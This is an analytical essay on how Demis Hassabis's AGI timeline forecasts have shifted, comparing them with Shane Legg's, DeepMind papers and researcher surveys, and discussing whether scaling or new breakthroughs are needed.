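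Someone who names the same year every time has a drift of 0. Someone who always thinks AGI is 20 years away has a drift of +1, because their predicted date moves one year later each year. A negative drift means the predicted date is getting earlier. At −1, the predicted wait shrinks by two years for each year that passes.

### Shane Legg and the year 2028

The most useful comparison is with Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and became its chief AGI scientist. The two men saw much the same research, so any difference between their forecasts probably comes from how they interpreted it.

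In a blog post at the end of 2011, when DeepMind was about a year old, Legg wrote that he was again leaving his prediction for human-level AGI unchanged. His prediction was "a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025", provided that nothing like a nuclear war happened first. Patel quoted the post to him years later in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*.

In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. The waiting time itself is lopsided, since it can't be less than zero but can be very long. The curve rises quickly to a peak, which is the mode or single likeliest date, and then trails off slowly. The median, by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, comes after the mode. The mean comes later still, because a few very late dates pull the average up. The three are related by a simple formula, if each is a number of years from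 the start of the forecast:

median = cube root of (mean × mean × mode)

Legg's mean is 16 years from the start of 2012, and his mode is 13. His median is therefore just under 15 years, or about 2027.

In an interview on the website LessWrong the same year, Legg estimated a 50% chance by 2028, according to TIME. That makes 2028 the median, whereas it was the mean in his blog post, a difference of only a year. But he was much less certain in the interview, giving 2050 as the date for a 90% chance, while the curve in his blog post reaches 90% around 2036.

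Legg gave the same central date in October 2023, when he told Patel there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. He said he had formed this view around 2001, after Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* persuaded him that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades. He reasoned that algorithms able to use them would become more and more valuable, so researchers would probably find some. He then worked out that in the 2020s it should be possible to train a model on far more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and he expected this to unlock AGI eventually.

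The date of 2001 is a later recollection, but it has some support. The words "once again" in the 2011 post mean that he had made the forecast before. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, describes a talk that Legg gave in London in October 2009, which ended with a frightening scenario for the early 2020s. (A scenario is not a forecast, but it shows which decade he was worried about.)

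Legg was extrapolating trends in computing and data, and those trends continued, which helps explain why his date didn't change. Hassabis seems to have been thinking about how many breakthroughs were still missing, and that number changed as language models improved.

In both 2011 and October 2023, Legg gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, but the progress of those twelve years must have made him considerably more optimistic about the next few. In 2011 he also gave a 10% chance by 2018, and a straight line between the two estimates puts the chance of AGI before October 2023 at about a third. AGI had not arrived by then, which on its own should have lowered his estimate for 2028 to about 25%, or (50 − 33) ÷ (100 − 33).

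Legg's forecast is also the best evidence for Hassabis's claim that DeepMind was always a 20-year project, because it shows that one founder had a date close to 2030 in mind when the company was young. But it makes it harder to argue that Hassabis was being discreet when he said "decades away" in 2016, since there was little point in hiding a date that his co-founder had already put on the internet. He may have thought Legg was too optimistic.

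In December 2025 Legg told the broadcaster Hannah Fry that "minimal AGI" had a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. He defined this target more specifically than before, as an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people can. Full AGI, which could also develop new scientific theories or compose symphonies, would follow three to six years later, around 2031 to 2034. This doesn't look like a retreat from his 2023 forecast, since he told Patel then that AGI meant doing the cognitive things "that people can typically do". It is less clear what he meant in 2011, when he called "human level" a rather vague term.

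### What DeepMind has put in writing

DeepMind's researchers have been vaguer about dates in print than either founder has been in interviews. Their best-known framework, "Levels of AGI" (2023), ranks systems against skilled adults but doesn't forecast when they will arrive. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a "Competent" system performs at the 50th percentile across most tasks, an "Expert" at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Any forecast needs to specify a level, because AGI by 2030 is a much bolder prediction at the 99th percentile than at the 50th.

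DeepMind's most explicit statement about timing is in a long safety paper from April 2025, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) write that they are "highly uncertain" but find it "plausible" that by 2030 developers will build AI that matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They use 2030 as a planning assumption, to justify concentrating on safety methods that a developer could add to existing training at short notice. A 20% chance would justify that almost as well as a 60% chance, so "plausible" is a weak claim about the date. In the blog post announcing the paper, *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) wrote that AGI "could be here within the coming years", but they used a lower standard, defining AGI as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks.

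Shah and colleagues also doubted forecasters, citing an analysis of 95 predictions made before 2015. It found that experts' predictions contradicted each other and looked no different from those of non-experts. It also found that an unusually large number of people had predicted AI in 15 to 25 years. Legg's 2011 forecast was 17 years ahead and DeepMind's plan was for 20, so both fall in that range.

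*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets AGI at a lower level, the median human on most cognitive tasks, and is no more precise about when it will come. It says that AGI may come within reach "perhaps within the next decade or less", but that it could take longer than a few years. The text mentions an AI proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture in quantum computing that dates from November 2026, so this wording still stood after Hassabis had told the Wall Street Journal to expect AGI in two to three years.

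*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) also differs from Hassabis, who treats creativity as one of the most important tests. The paper proposes to test systems on ten cognitive faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, and to compare the results with those of adults who have finished secondary school. It leaves creativity out of the ten because judgements of quality are subjective.

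In 2025 Hassabis was, if anything, more cautious than his researchers. The Decoder noted that he had recently put early AGI systems five to ten years away, so the paper's date of 2030 was at the early end of his range. In May 2026 he told Axios (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026) that AGI could arrive in four years or sooner, because he was more confident that the industry had found the right technical path. By October he was giving an earlier date than the papers, apparently for a more demanding kind of AGI.

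The papers aren't a fully independent check on the founders, because Legg is an author of all four documents from 2025 and 2026, though Hassabis is an author of none. Texts that a dozen or more people must agree on also tend to be vague. Still, if Google had wanted to promote early dates for commercial reasons, its researchers' papers would have been a respectable place to do it, and the dates in them are less precise than those Hassabis gives journalists.

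### What other researchers expected

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has asked AI researchers for their forecasts in three similar surveys. The first, in 2016, received 352 responses, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). The second, in 2022, had 738 participants. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the third and largest, conducted in autumn 2023 with 2,778 people who had published in six leading conferences and journals the year before. The main question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

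The combined answer was a 50% chance by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey, and by 2047 in the 2023 survey, which followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The 2023 survey covered more conferences than the earlier ones, but Grace and colleagues found that this made no notable difference.

To get these dates, the researchers fitted a curve to each respondent's three pairs of years and probabilities, averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50%. The dates are therefore not the middle respondent's answers, though people often call them medians. In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, the analyst warns that combining the curves by median instead would change the numbers a lot, but has very little confidence that it would be an improvement.

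The wording of the question changed the forecasts more than the year between the last two surveys did. In 2023, respondents who had to name a year for a given probability put a 50% chance of automating all tasks 17 years away, in about 2040. Those who had to give a probability for a given year put it 34 years away, in about 2057. When the researchers asked about automating all occupations instead, the combined answer was 2116.

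The size of the 2023 revision also suggests that researchers didn't hold their earlier dates firmly. They brought the general milestone forward by thirteen years, but the 32 narrower tasks in both surveys by only one year on average. Their forecasts were still too late. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that in 2022 they didn't expect AI to write simple Python code until around 2027. In 2023 they expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Three years later, Genewein and colleagues cited a proof built with AI about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, which are the subject of one of those prize problems.

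Hassabis's "decades away" was an ordinary opinion in 2016, and perhaps an optimistic one if he meant two decades. Some experts expected human-level AI sooner. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) found a median date of around 2040 to 2050 for an even chance of it, but the sample included attendees of AGI conferences, who gave the earliest dates.

By January 2026, AI Impacts had posted no results from a newer survey on its blog. For *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Dean and Lifland (2025) collected answers from 421 people between November 2024 and January 2025. The research group Epoch AI reports that half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. It also describes them as mostly junior professionals with views typical of people who work on AI safety, so comparing them with the researchers surveyed in 2023 would exaggerate the change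 in forecasts.

Forecasting platforms collect predictions from anyone and continuously update the combined estimate. Shah and colleagues give figures from one of them, Metaculus, for a demanding version of the Turing test. Three judges each interview an AI and three humans for two hours apiece, and the AI passes if it fools at least two judges. Forecasters put the chance of a pass by 2029 at 26% in May 2020 and 80% in late October 2024. Hassabis's estimates moved in the same direction, although he doesn't think much of the Turing test.

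The heads of rival companies are a less demanding comparison. Fortune (2025) noted that DeepMind's "plausible by 2030" was slightly later than what its competitors were saying. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AI to surpass humans in "almost everything" within two to three years, which means 2027 or 2028. OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company knew how to build AGI, but the remarks Fortune quotes contain no date.

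### The drift of each forecast

The table uses the midpoint of Hassabis's October 2026 forecast and two readings of "decades".

| Forecaster | Earlier forecast | Later forecast | Years between | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, if "decades" meant 20 years | 2036 (said in February 2016) | April 2029 (said in October 2026) | 10.7 | −0.6 |
| Hassabis, if it meant 30 years | 2046 (said in February 2016) | April 2029 (said in October 2026) | 10.7 | −1.6 |
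| Legg | 2028 (said in 2011) | 2028 (said in 2023) | 12 | 0 |
| Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | 2061 (2016 survey) | 2047 (2023 survey) | 7 | −2.0 |

Hassabis was much less steady than Legg and probably somewhat steadier than researchers in general. The comparison with the survey is fairer over the same seven years, from 2016 to May 2023. Using the latest date he allowed, his drift in that period was between −0.4 and −1.8 on the same two readings of "decades". The researchers' forecasts kept turning out too late, so moving a date earlier was a reasonable response to events, and a lower drift is not automatically better.

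Almost all the uncertainty about Hassabis comes from the word "decades", which could also mean 40 years. That reading would make his drift about −2.5 and put him beyond the survey. He had said "many decades away" in the British Museum lecture a few months earlier, which makes the longer readings more likely.

As well as drifting over the decade, Hassabis's forecast swung over shorter periods. In January 2025, its midpoint was January 2029. A year later he said five to ten years, which put the midpoint in mid-2033. Nine months after that, it was April 2029. Both swings were more than four years, nearly as large as the smallest drift consistent with his statements over the whole decade. They may reflect different definitions or interviewers as much as changes of mind.

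The forecasters weren't predicting the same thing, either. The survey question covered every task, including physical work, and required machines to do the work more cheaply than people. Legg's 2028 date is for a machine that can do what people typically can. Hassabis's definition requires a machine that can match the best scientists and artists, which is close to what Legg now calls full AGI and expects around 2031 to 2034. For most of DeepMind's history, Legg was the more optimistic of the two. If Hassabis was still using his strict definition in October 2026, he now expects the same thing at least a year or two sooner than Legg did in December 2025, although Legg may have moved his date earlier since then.

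## Scaling or new breakthroughs: what he says is still missing

Hassabis's dates for AGI depend on how many inventions he thinks researchers still have to make. In 2016 he expected several. In July 2025 he thought there was an even chance that scaling existing methods would be enough. If it wasn't, he thought the field might need "one or two more big breakthroughs". He has stayed close to that position since, though he has wavered about which outcome is more likely.

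### From Atari to Go

In his 2016 Oxford lecture, Hassabis said that deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, would have to be combined with reinforcement learning, memory and other advances. Many of his ideas about what to add came from neuroscience, though he told Patel that the brain gave DeepMind a direction rather than exact algorithms. In a December 2025 episode of Google DeepMind's podcast, transcribed by Versolexis, he recalled that the original plan was to build towards AGI incrementally and analyse each system.

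DeepMind's first big result was DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games. Hassabis described it at Stanford in 2026, in the conversation that McDowell published. The team began with Pong, in which two bats hit a ball back and forth. DQN received the roughly 20,000 pixels on the screen, with no information about where the ball was or how fast it was moving. A neural network turned the pixels into an estimate, for each possible action, of how many points the program could expect if it took that action and played well afterwards. After every move, a reinforcement learning method called Q-learning nudged the estimate towards a target:

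target = reward just received + γ × (highest estimate for any action in the next position)

The discount γ is slightly below 1, so early rewards count for more than late ones. If γ is 0.99, a point 50 moves away is worth about 0.6 of a point now. Over many games, this rule passes credit back from the ball getting past the opponent to the bat movement that caused it.

For what felt to Hassabis like six months, but may have been two, DQN lost 21–0 to the game's built-in opponent. The company's money was running down, and he wondered whether they were ten or twenty years too early. Then DQN won a point, and soon it was winning games.

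DQN also used experience replay, which has a parallel in the brain. It stored past moves and trained on random samples of them, so it didn't learn only from the last few seconds of play. But it chose each move using only the four most recent frames, and it didn't plan ahead. This made it good at games of quick reactions and poor at games where the player has to find a key, remember it and plan a route to a door. DeepMind worked on memory with systems such as neural Turing machines, networks that learn to write information to a separate store and read it back.

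AlphaGo added planning. It combined neural networks with Monte Carlo tree search, which works roughly like this:

1. Start from the current position and follow the moves that have looked best so far, with a bonus for moves that the search has hardly tried.
2. At a new position, use the networks to estimate which moves are plausible and who is likely to win.
3. Carry that estimate back along the path and update the average value of each move on it.
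4. After thousands of repetitions, play the move that the search has visited most often.

The networks make the search manageable. Hassabis told Patel that before each move, a traditional chess program such as Deep Blue might examine millions of possibilities, AlphaGo or AlphaZero tens of thousands, and a human world champion a few hundred. He concluded that the better a player's model of the game, the less it has to search.

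### Adding search to a language model

Language models were not part of DeepMind's original bet. Hassabis told Patel that the founders chose reinforcement learning, search and deep learning because they were general and needed little hand-written knowledge. 虎嗅网's *DeepMind往事* (2026), an essay by a member of a Chinese AI lab, argues that he looked down on language models and that OpenAI's route overtook his. But Hassabis said DeepMind moved resources once scaling showed results, because a true scientist "can't get too dogmatic" about an idea, according to TeamDay's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*. He could have responded sensibly to the evidence and still have been slow to anticipate it. The claim that one route beat the other is also too simple, since developers use reinforcement learning to turn a raw language model into a useful assistant. They usually have people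 rate the model's answers, then train it to make highly rated kinds of answer more likely.

By February 2024 Hassabis was calling scaling "an empirical question". He told Patel that nobody knew whether it would stop producing gains and that Google should push it as hard as possible to find out. He expected large models to be part of the final AGI system but said they "probably won't be enough on their own". He wanted to add planning of the kind AlphaZero used.

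In Go, each branch of the search is a move, while with a language model it would be a step in an argument or a plan. The model generates several possible next steps, each is scored, and the program extends only the promising ones until it has a complete chain. If the model generates five options at each of ten steps, there are 5¹⁰ possible chains, or almost ten million. If a better model narrows the options to two, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024. This is why Hassabis saw scaling and search as complementary, since a larger and more accurate model would greatly reduce the computation needed for the search.

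The difficulty is in the scoring because, as Patel pointed out, a line of reasoning often has no result as clear as a win in Go. Hassabis agreed that goals are much harder to specify in the real world, but said that in science there is usually a way to specify them. That is plausible for predicting a protein's shape, which researchers can check against an experiment, but less so for deciding which question to study, which he described in the same interview as the hardest part of science.

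He also considered leaving out human knowledge, as AlphaZero did, and saw no reason in theory why AGI couldn't start from nothing too, but he thought it would be much slower than starting with what people have already put on the web. He gave the same order in December 2025: first a general system like AlphaGo, which builds on human knowledge, and later one like AlphaZero, which discovers knowledge for itself.

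### Half the effort on each

In February 2024 Hassabis told Patel to think of half of Google DeepMind's effort as going into scaling and half into inventing new architectures and algorithms. He repeated the split to Fridman in July 2025 and on the company podcast that December, making it one of his most consistent statements about running the organisation.

It is unclear whether the split refers to staff, money or computing power, and he introduces it with phrases like "you can think of". The categories also overlap. He told Kantrowitz in January 2026 that scaling "also involves innovation", and he has often said that invention needs a lot of computing power, because some ideas fail in small tests but work in large ones. Inventing a better way to train a bigger Gemini, for example, could count as either. The figure is probably best read as a policy that neither activity should leave the other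 short of resources.

### What turned out to be easier than he expected

Hassabis has said at least twice that AI turned out not to need something he had expected it to need. For example, he had thought that AI might need another algorithmic advance, perhaps one closer to how the brain works, to learn abstract concepts, but in 2024 he told Patel that large models clearly had some. He still thought that explicit, neatly defined concepts might need a new method, but the models had learned something similar implicitly.

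He was also surprised by how much models learned about the world from text. He suggested that language may contain more knowledge of the physical world than linguists had thought, and that the people who rate models' answers pass on some of their own experience of that world through their ratings.

The other case is intuitive physics, such as knowing that a glass pushed off a table may shatter and spill. Hassabis told Fridman in 2025 that five or ten years earlier he would have said a system probably had to act in the world to learn this, either with a robot's body or at least in a simulation. Some theories in neuroscience hold that perception depends on action. Then Google's video generator Veo learned to produce convincing liquids and materials from videos, which he found "pretty surprising".

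The evidence about physics is the weaker of the two. Veo's clips were about eight seconds long, and Hassabis judged them by whether they looked right at a glance. He compared Veo's understanding to a child's, not a physicist's. In December 2025, he said that generated worlds could contain false physics and that his researchers were using game engines to build a test for it. He gave up the idea that intuitive physics requires action, but he still thought robots needed more than text, because some knowledge, such as smells or the angles of a robot's motors, was very hard to put into words and had to come from experience.

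These admissions are believable because they are awkward for Hassabis, whose company prides itself on invention. Both times he had overestimated how much invention AI would need, which is also a reason to be sceptical of whatever he says is missing now.

### How many breakthroughs, and how likely

Hassabis has used the phrase "one or two more big breakthroughs" since at least July 2025, when he asked Fridman whether a series of small improvements would be enough or the field needed one or two big advances. Three years earlier, he had told Fridman that "maybe there's a few more still needed", so his estimate had probably fallen slightly.

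His estimate has hardly changed since. Aperture's *Demis Hassabis AGI 框架与判断* (2026), a page of notes on his talk to Y Combinator in April 2026, again gives one or two. The exception is an undated Bloomberg interview in which, according to Stellar Moments, he said "one or two breakthroughs, maybe a small handful, less than five". Without a date, we can't tell whether his estimate was rising or falling.

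His view of whether AGI needs these breakthroughs at all has changed more often.

| When | How many | Does AGI need them? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | one or two | "kind of 50/50" | Fridman |
| December 2025, to Axios | one or two | yes (paraphrase) | TeamDay |
| December 2025, company podcast | no number | probably | Versolexis |
| January 2026 | one or two | probably | Kantrowitz |
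| About April 2026, 20VC podcast | no number | 50/50 | Versolexis |
| April 2026, to Y Combinator | one or two | 50/50 (paraphrase) | Aperture |
| Undated, to Bloomberg | up to four | 50/50 (paraphrase) | Stellar Moments |

In July 2025, Hassabis thought there was an even chance that AGI would need something new. By January 2026 he thought it probably would, and by April he was back at an even chance. His predicted dates for AGI were also latest in December and January, when he said five to ten years, and had come back to around 2030 by the spring. This is some evidence that he connects the two beliefs and isn't just repeating a familiar line about each.

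The July 2025 statements also fit together numerically. He gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 and put the chance that existing methods would suffice at 50%. If p is the chance of AGI by 2030 when existing methods suffice and q is the chance when they don't, then

0.5p + 0.5q = 0.5, so p + q = 1.

He didn't need to believe that breakthroughs would arrive on schedule. He could have thought, for example, that AGI by 2030 was 80% likely if scaling was enough and only 20% likely if it wasn't.

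The forecast of two to three years that Kanchwala reported in October 2026 is harder to reconcile with 50/50. Hassabis attached no probability to it, but suppose he meant 70%. Then p + q would be 1.4, and even if AGI were certain to arrive in time by scaling, it would still need a 40% chance of arriving in time through a breakthrough that nobody had announced. Researchers would have to make the discovery, test it at scale and build it into a full system in about three years. More than five years passed between the transformer's publication and ChatGPT's release. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026) sets the new forecast beside the gaps Hassabis had listed in April and concludes that AGI remains a promise until someone closes them.

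His forecast may be shorter because he has become more confident that nothing big is missing. In May he told Axios that agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, were "really happening now". Another possible reason is that he has seen promising unpublished work inside Google.

### What he listed in 2026

In the Y Combinator talk, Hassabis named continual learning, long-term reasoning and some aspects of memory as unsolved, and said "all of these are going to be required for AGI", according to StationLM's *How to Build the Future*. This doesn't contradict the 50/50 estimate, because scaling might produce some of these abilities without a breakthrough.

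Hassabis mentions continual learning most often. Developers spend months training a model and then release it, after which its weights stay fixed. It can use a new fact from a conversation, but it doesn't keep it. Continuing to train the model on each new experience could help it keep such facts, but this tends to overwrite what it knew before. On the 20VC podcast in about April 2026, which Versolexis transcribed, Hassabis said that the brain replays the day's memories during sleep and works some of them into what it already knows. He suspected that AI needs something similar. DQN used a simple version of this, called experience replay, to learn Atari games over a decade ago, but an Atari game is tiny and unchanging compared with everything that Gemini's users might teach it.

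Memory is a related problem. Developers have extended the context window, the amount of material a model can take into account at once, to a million tokens, or fragments of words and images. According to Aperture's notes, Hassabis complained that a million tokens cover only about 20 minutes of live video. He told Kantrowitz that the brain stores just the important things and that AI should too. In 2024 he had asked for something more modest, a system that could remember what a user had said a hundred conversations ago.

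Hassabis has listed planning among the missing abilities since DeepMind's early years, but he now means planning over years. He told Kantrowitz that someone may spend four years on a degree to have a better job in ten, and that current systems can't make plans like that. He thinks world models would help. A world model predicts how a situation will develop and what an action will change, so a robot could use one to simulate several ways of doing a task before it moved. Google DeepMind's Genie generates interactive worlds, and the company's researchers have put SIMA, an agent that follows spoken or written instructions, inside them. Genie can then generate an endless supply of tasks for SIMA to practise on, though SIMA could learn inaccurate physics from Genie's worlds.

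The last item is consistency. Hassabis calls models' uneven performance "jagged intelligence" and has explained some of it. Models miscount the letters in a word, for instance, partly because they receive text in chunks and may not process individual letters. He expects developers to fix such cases one by one and then see what is left. A deeper problem is that models don't reliably detect their own uncertainty. A language model calculates a probability for each next word, but that isn't a measure of confidence that the whole statement is true. AlphaFold does give a confidence score for each part of a protein, and Hassabis said on the company podcast that Gemini needs something comparable. For now, he said, talking to a model can be like talking to someone on a bad day who says the first thing that comes to mind.

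Continual learning wasn't among the missing abilities Hassabis listed for Patel in 2024. It may have become more prominent because other problems became less pressing, as would be expected if the field is making progress. Or researchers may keep discovering new obstacles as they get closer to AGI, in which case "one or two" would always be an underestimate.

### The argument that scaling is enough

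Hassabis mistakenly thought that AI would need a new algorithm to learn concepts and a body to learn physics. Large models learned much of both from more data and computing power, and a believer in scaling would say that they will acquire memory and planning the same way. Researchers could lengthen context windows, train models on longer tasks, and retrain them often enough that users hardly notice that they don't learn in between. This approach might work, though it would be inelegant.

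Developers can also scale more than one thing. Hassabis told Fridman that Google was still getting gains from the initial training on large amounts of data, from the later training that refines a model's behaviour, and from giving a finished model more time to think. He wasn't very worried about running out of data, because models can produce their own exercises in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. If better models speed up research, scaling may also help produce any breakthrough that is still missing. Hassabis told Axios in May 2026 that there was already "soft self-improvement", in the sense that coding agents make engineers much more productive.

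His reply is that scaling works but gets more expensive. A typical scaling law has the form

prediction error = A × (computing power)⁻ᵏ

where A and k are constants that researchers measure. If k is 0.05, ten times as much computing power reduces the error by about 11%, and the next 11% costs ten times as much again. Hassabis said in December 2025 that people wrongly treat returns as either exponential or zero, when there is "a lot of room" in between.

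His more fundamental doubt is whether AI systems can invent. In July 2025 he told Fridman that existing systems were good at "hill climbing", or improving something step by step, but that none had unequivocally shown a big leap. His example was AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses language models to improve algorithms. It had found faster ways to multiply matrices, but he doubted that it could have invented the transformer in 2017. The disproofs of the unit distance and Jacobian conjectures in 2026 make this doubt less convincing, because they are hard to describe as small steps. But crediting them to scaling alone would require knowing that the models behind them used no important new method.

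### The argument that language models are a dead end

Hassabis associates the opposite view with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks for recognising images. One argument for it is that text leaves out most of what people and animals know about the physical world, so a system that learns by predicting text starts from the wrong material. Another is that mistakes accumulate. If each step of a task carries a 1% chance of an unrecoverable error, a 100-step task succeeds only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). The failures that Hassabis complains about also support this view. After years of growth, the models still didn't learn from experience and still made mistakes on elementary questions, as one would expect if the basic design were wrong.

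Hassabis accepts many of these observations but not the conclusion. He told Kantrowitz that the only debate in his mind was whether large models would be "a key component or the only component" of AGI, and he gave the 20VC podcast almost the same answer. These models already do impressive things and still improve with scale, so he expects researchers to build on them rather than replace them. Google also trains Gemini on images and video, which partly answers the complaint about text. The calculation about accumulating mistakes assumes that the model never detects one, and he wants models to use their thinking time to check their answers. He admitted in December 2025 that they didn't yet do this consistently and were perhaps halfway there.

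Hassabis and LeCun seem to disagree less than the phrase "dead end" suggests. Hassabis also wants world models, and has counted them among the possible missing breakthroughs. He is happy to combine neural networks with other methods, as AlphaGo did. They disagree about whether the half of Google DeepMind's effort that goes into scaling is building the core of AGI, as Hassabis thinks, or whether much of it is building a very useful product that AGI won't need.

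### What would show that he is wrong

Hassabis gave bigger models an even chance of reaching AGI, so neither outcome could refute that estimate. His firmer claims are easier to test. He told Kantrowitz he was sure that large foundation models would be a key component of AGI, which would be wrong if somebody built AGI without one. In January 2026 he thought something new was probably necessary, which would look wrong if a larger model of the same design passed his tests for AGI. His estimate that "less than five" breakthroughs were still needed would be wrong if the field needed ten.

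An agreed definition of a single breakthrough would help. His standard example is the transformer, but he told Patel that DeepMind had published earlier work on attention, the transformer's central mechanism, and that the transformer was a more elegant and general version. The transformer could therefore count as a single breakthrough or as the last of several smaller advances. A future solution to continual learning could be just as hard to count.

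Reasoning models already pose this problem. These language models work through a question in writing before they answer, and developers train them with reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. In February 2024 Hassabis said that current models lacked a way to chain thoughts together and search through the possibilities. Reasoning models became widespread over the following year and supplied at least part of that ability. Yet in July 2025 he described thinking time as something else to scale and didn't say that one of the missing breakthroughs had arrived. In a transcript of the Y Combinator talk, he describes thinking modes as aspects of AlphaGo's methods "coming back now" and says his researchers are looking again at tree search.

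Reasoning models should probably count as a large part of what Hassabis asked for in 2024, though there is a fair case against counting them. They mostly write one long line of thought, with some backtracking, while AlphaGo explored a tree of alternatives and used a network to evaluate each position. Reasoning models also combined existing methods, but so did AlphaGo, which Hassabis counts as a breakthrough. He has never explained how reasoning models affected the number of breakthroughs he says are still needed, so it is impossible to tell whether "one or two" in 2026 refers to the same missing pieces as "one or two" in 2025.

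### Does the position suit Google?

The view that AGI may need new breakthroughs suits Google. Hassabis told Fridman that if AGI required another advance like AlphaGo or the transformer, "I would back us to be the place that does that". He said he liked it when the work got harder, because inventing something is harder than copying it quickly. On 20VC he predicted that labs able to invent new algorithms would gain a growing advantage as the existing ideas stopped producing gains. An investor who believed him would have a reason to prefer Google to a competitor with a better chatbot.

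He supports this by claiming that Google Brain, Google Research and DeepMind produced about 90% of the breakthroughs behind modern AI (80 to 90% in the 2025 version). He doesn't say how he counted them. Even if the figure is right, the advantage may not last. For example, Google researchers published the transformer, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT. Hassabis said on 20VC that developers of open models usually need about six months to work out and reproduce the leading labs' ideas.

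Researchers can also leave. In July 2025, Hassabis praised the depth of Google's research bench to Fridman and named two people, including Noam Shazeer, who went to OpenAI less than a year later. When asked about the departures of Shazeer and John Jumper in June 2026, Hassabis said DeepMind still had the broadest research bench in the industry, according to AI科技大本营.

Still, commercial interest is a poor explanation for the belief itself. Hassabis said deep learning needed other advances in 2016, when Google had no chatbot to defend. Pure scaling would also suit Google, which he told Patel in 2024 would have the most computing power "by far" of any research lab that year. And if he were only promoting Google's research depth, he would have had little reason to return to 50/50 in April 2026 after saying in January that new breakthroughs were probably necessary. Google's interests show more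 clearly in the claim he nearly always adds to the estimate, that Google is the company most likely to make the breakthrough.

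## Science as the purpose, and the growth of Google's AI products

Hassabis has said since at least 2016 that he wants to use AI for science, both when DeepMind was a research laboratory with hardly any products and when he was running the teams behind Gemini. He uses the word "science" both for what he wants AGI to advance and for the way he thinks researchers should settle disagreements about AI and deal with its risks.

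### What he wants AGI for

On the morning after AlphaGo first beat Lee Sedol, in March 2016, Byford of the technology site The Verge interviewed Hassabis for *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on how AI will shape the future*. Byford asked how he expected humans, robots and AIs to interact in the distant future. Hassabis said what really excited him was using AI to speed up science. He wanted AI research assistants that would do the drudgery, find structure in huge amounts of data and pass it on to human experts. His example was CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where hard drives might hold evidence of undiscovered particles because nobody had got round to analysing the data.

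He had said much the same at Oxford two weeks earlier. Blopig's *Strachey Lecture*, by a protein researcher who attended, reports that he described his career goal as helping scientists tackle the big problems. Hassabis wrote in the Financial Times' *The mind in the machine* (2017) that the scientific method might be "the single most powerful idea humans have ever had". In his 2026 dialogue with Manyika, he called it "arguably the most important idea humanity has ever had".

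The problems he mentions have become grander. In a 2017 newspaper essay they were climate change, macroeconomics and Alzheimer's disease. In July 2025 he told Fridman he wanted AGI to help explain the nature of time and what separates living from non-living things, and to help settle whether P equals NP (whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve). He says these questions have haunted him since childhood, and he may well have left them out of the 2017 essay because it needed practical examples.

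"Solve everything else" is also a narrower goal than it sounds. Hassabis told Manyika that a problem suits today's AI if it involves searching an enormous number of combinations, has enough data or a good simulator to learn from, and has a clear quantity to maximise or minimise. Protein folding and Go meet all three conditions. Macroeconomics probably fails at least two, because economists have only a few dozen recessions to learn from and people disagree about what an economy should maximise.

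### Experiments as a way to settle disagreements

Hassabis told Byford that DeepMind cared about games only as a place to test its algorithms. He described a test that DeepMind hadn't yet run, in which AlphaGo would learn just by playing itself instead of starting with human games. He thought this would work, but that it would take longer and wouldn't make the program stronger. It worked better than he expected. In 2017 DeepMind's self-taught version won 100 games to nil against the version that had played Lee Sedol, though its better network accounts for some of the margin.

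A good experiment, he told Fridman, splits the possible hypotheses roughly in two, so that researchers learn as much from a failure as from a success. Information theory has a formula for this. If a yes-or-no experiment has a probability p of coming out "yes", it yields on average

information in bits = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

An experiment with even odds of success yields one bit of information, while one with a 95% chance of success yields about 0.29 bits. Ten experiments with even odds are enough to single out one hypothesis from 1,024.

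Hassabis has put the odds that scaling is enough for AGI at 50/50, so an experiment that settled the question would be very informative. But building bigger versions of Gemini is not a very good experiment by his own standard, because if a model falls short of AGI, a believer in scaling can always say that the next one will get there. Hassabis also told Fridman that each new version combines about six months of ideas about architecture, data and so on in one giant training run. That is a sensible way to make a better model, but outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from scale. Google's researchers presumably run cleaner comparisons on smaller models.

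### Measuring the risks

In the interviews, Hassabis began describing safety as a scientific problem later than he raised his other themes. When Byford asked about the distant future and mentioned "wild sci-fi places", Hassabis talked about research assistants and particle physics. At Oxford he had asked for a debate about ethics, which isn't the same as research. In July 2025 he told Fridman that the best response to uncertain risks was to use the scientific method to define them more precisely, and that this probably needed ten times more effort than it was getting. In Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026), he promised to be "as scientific about it as possible". He also thought the market would reward safe AI, because banks and insurers would want guarantees about the systems they bought.

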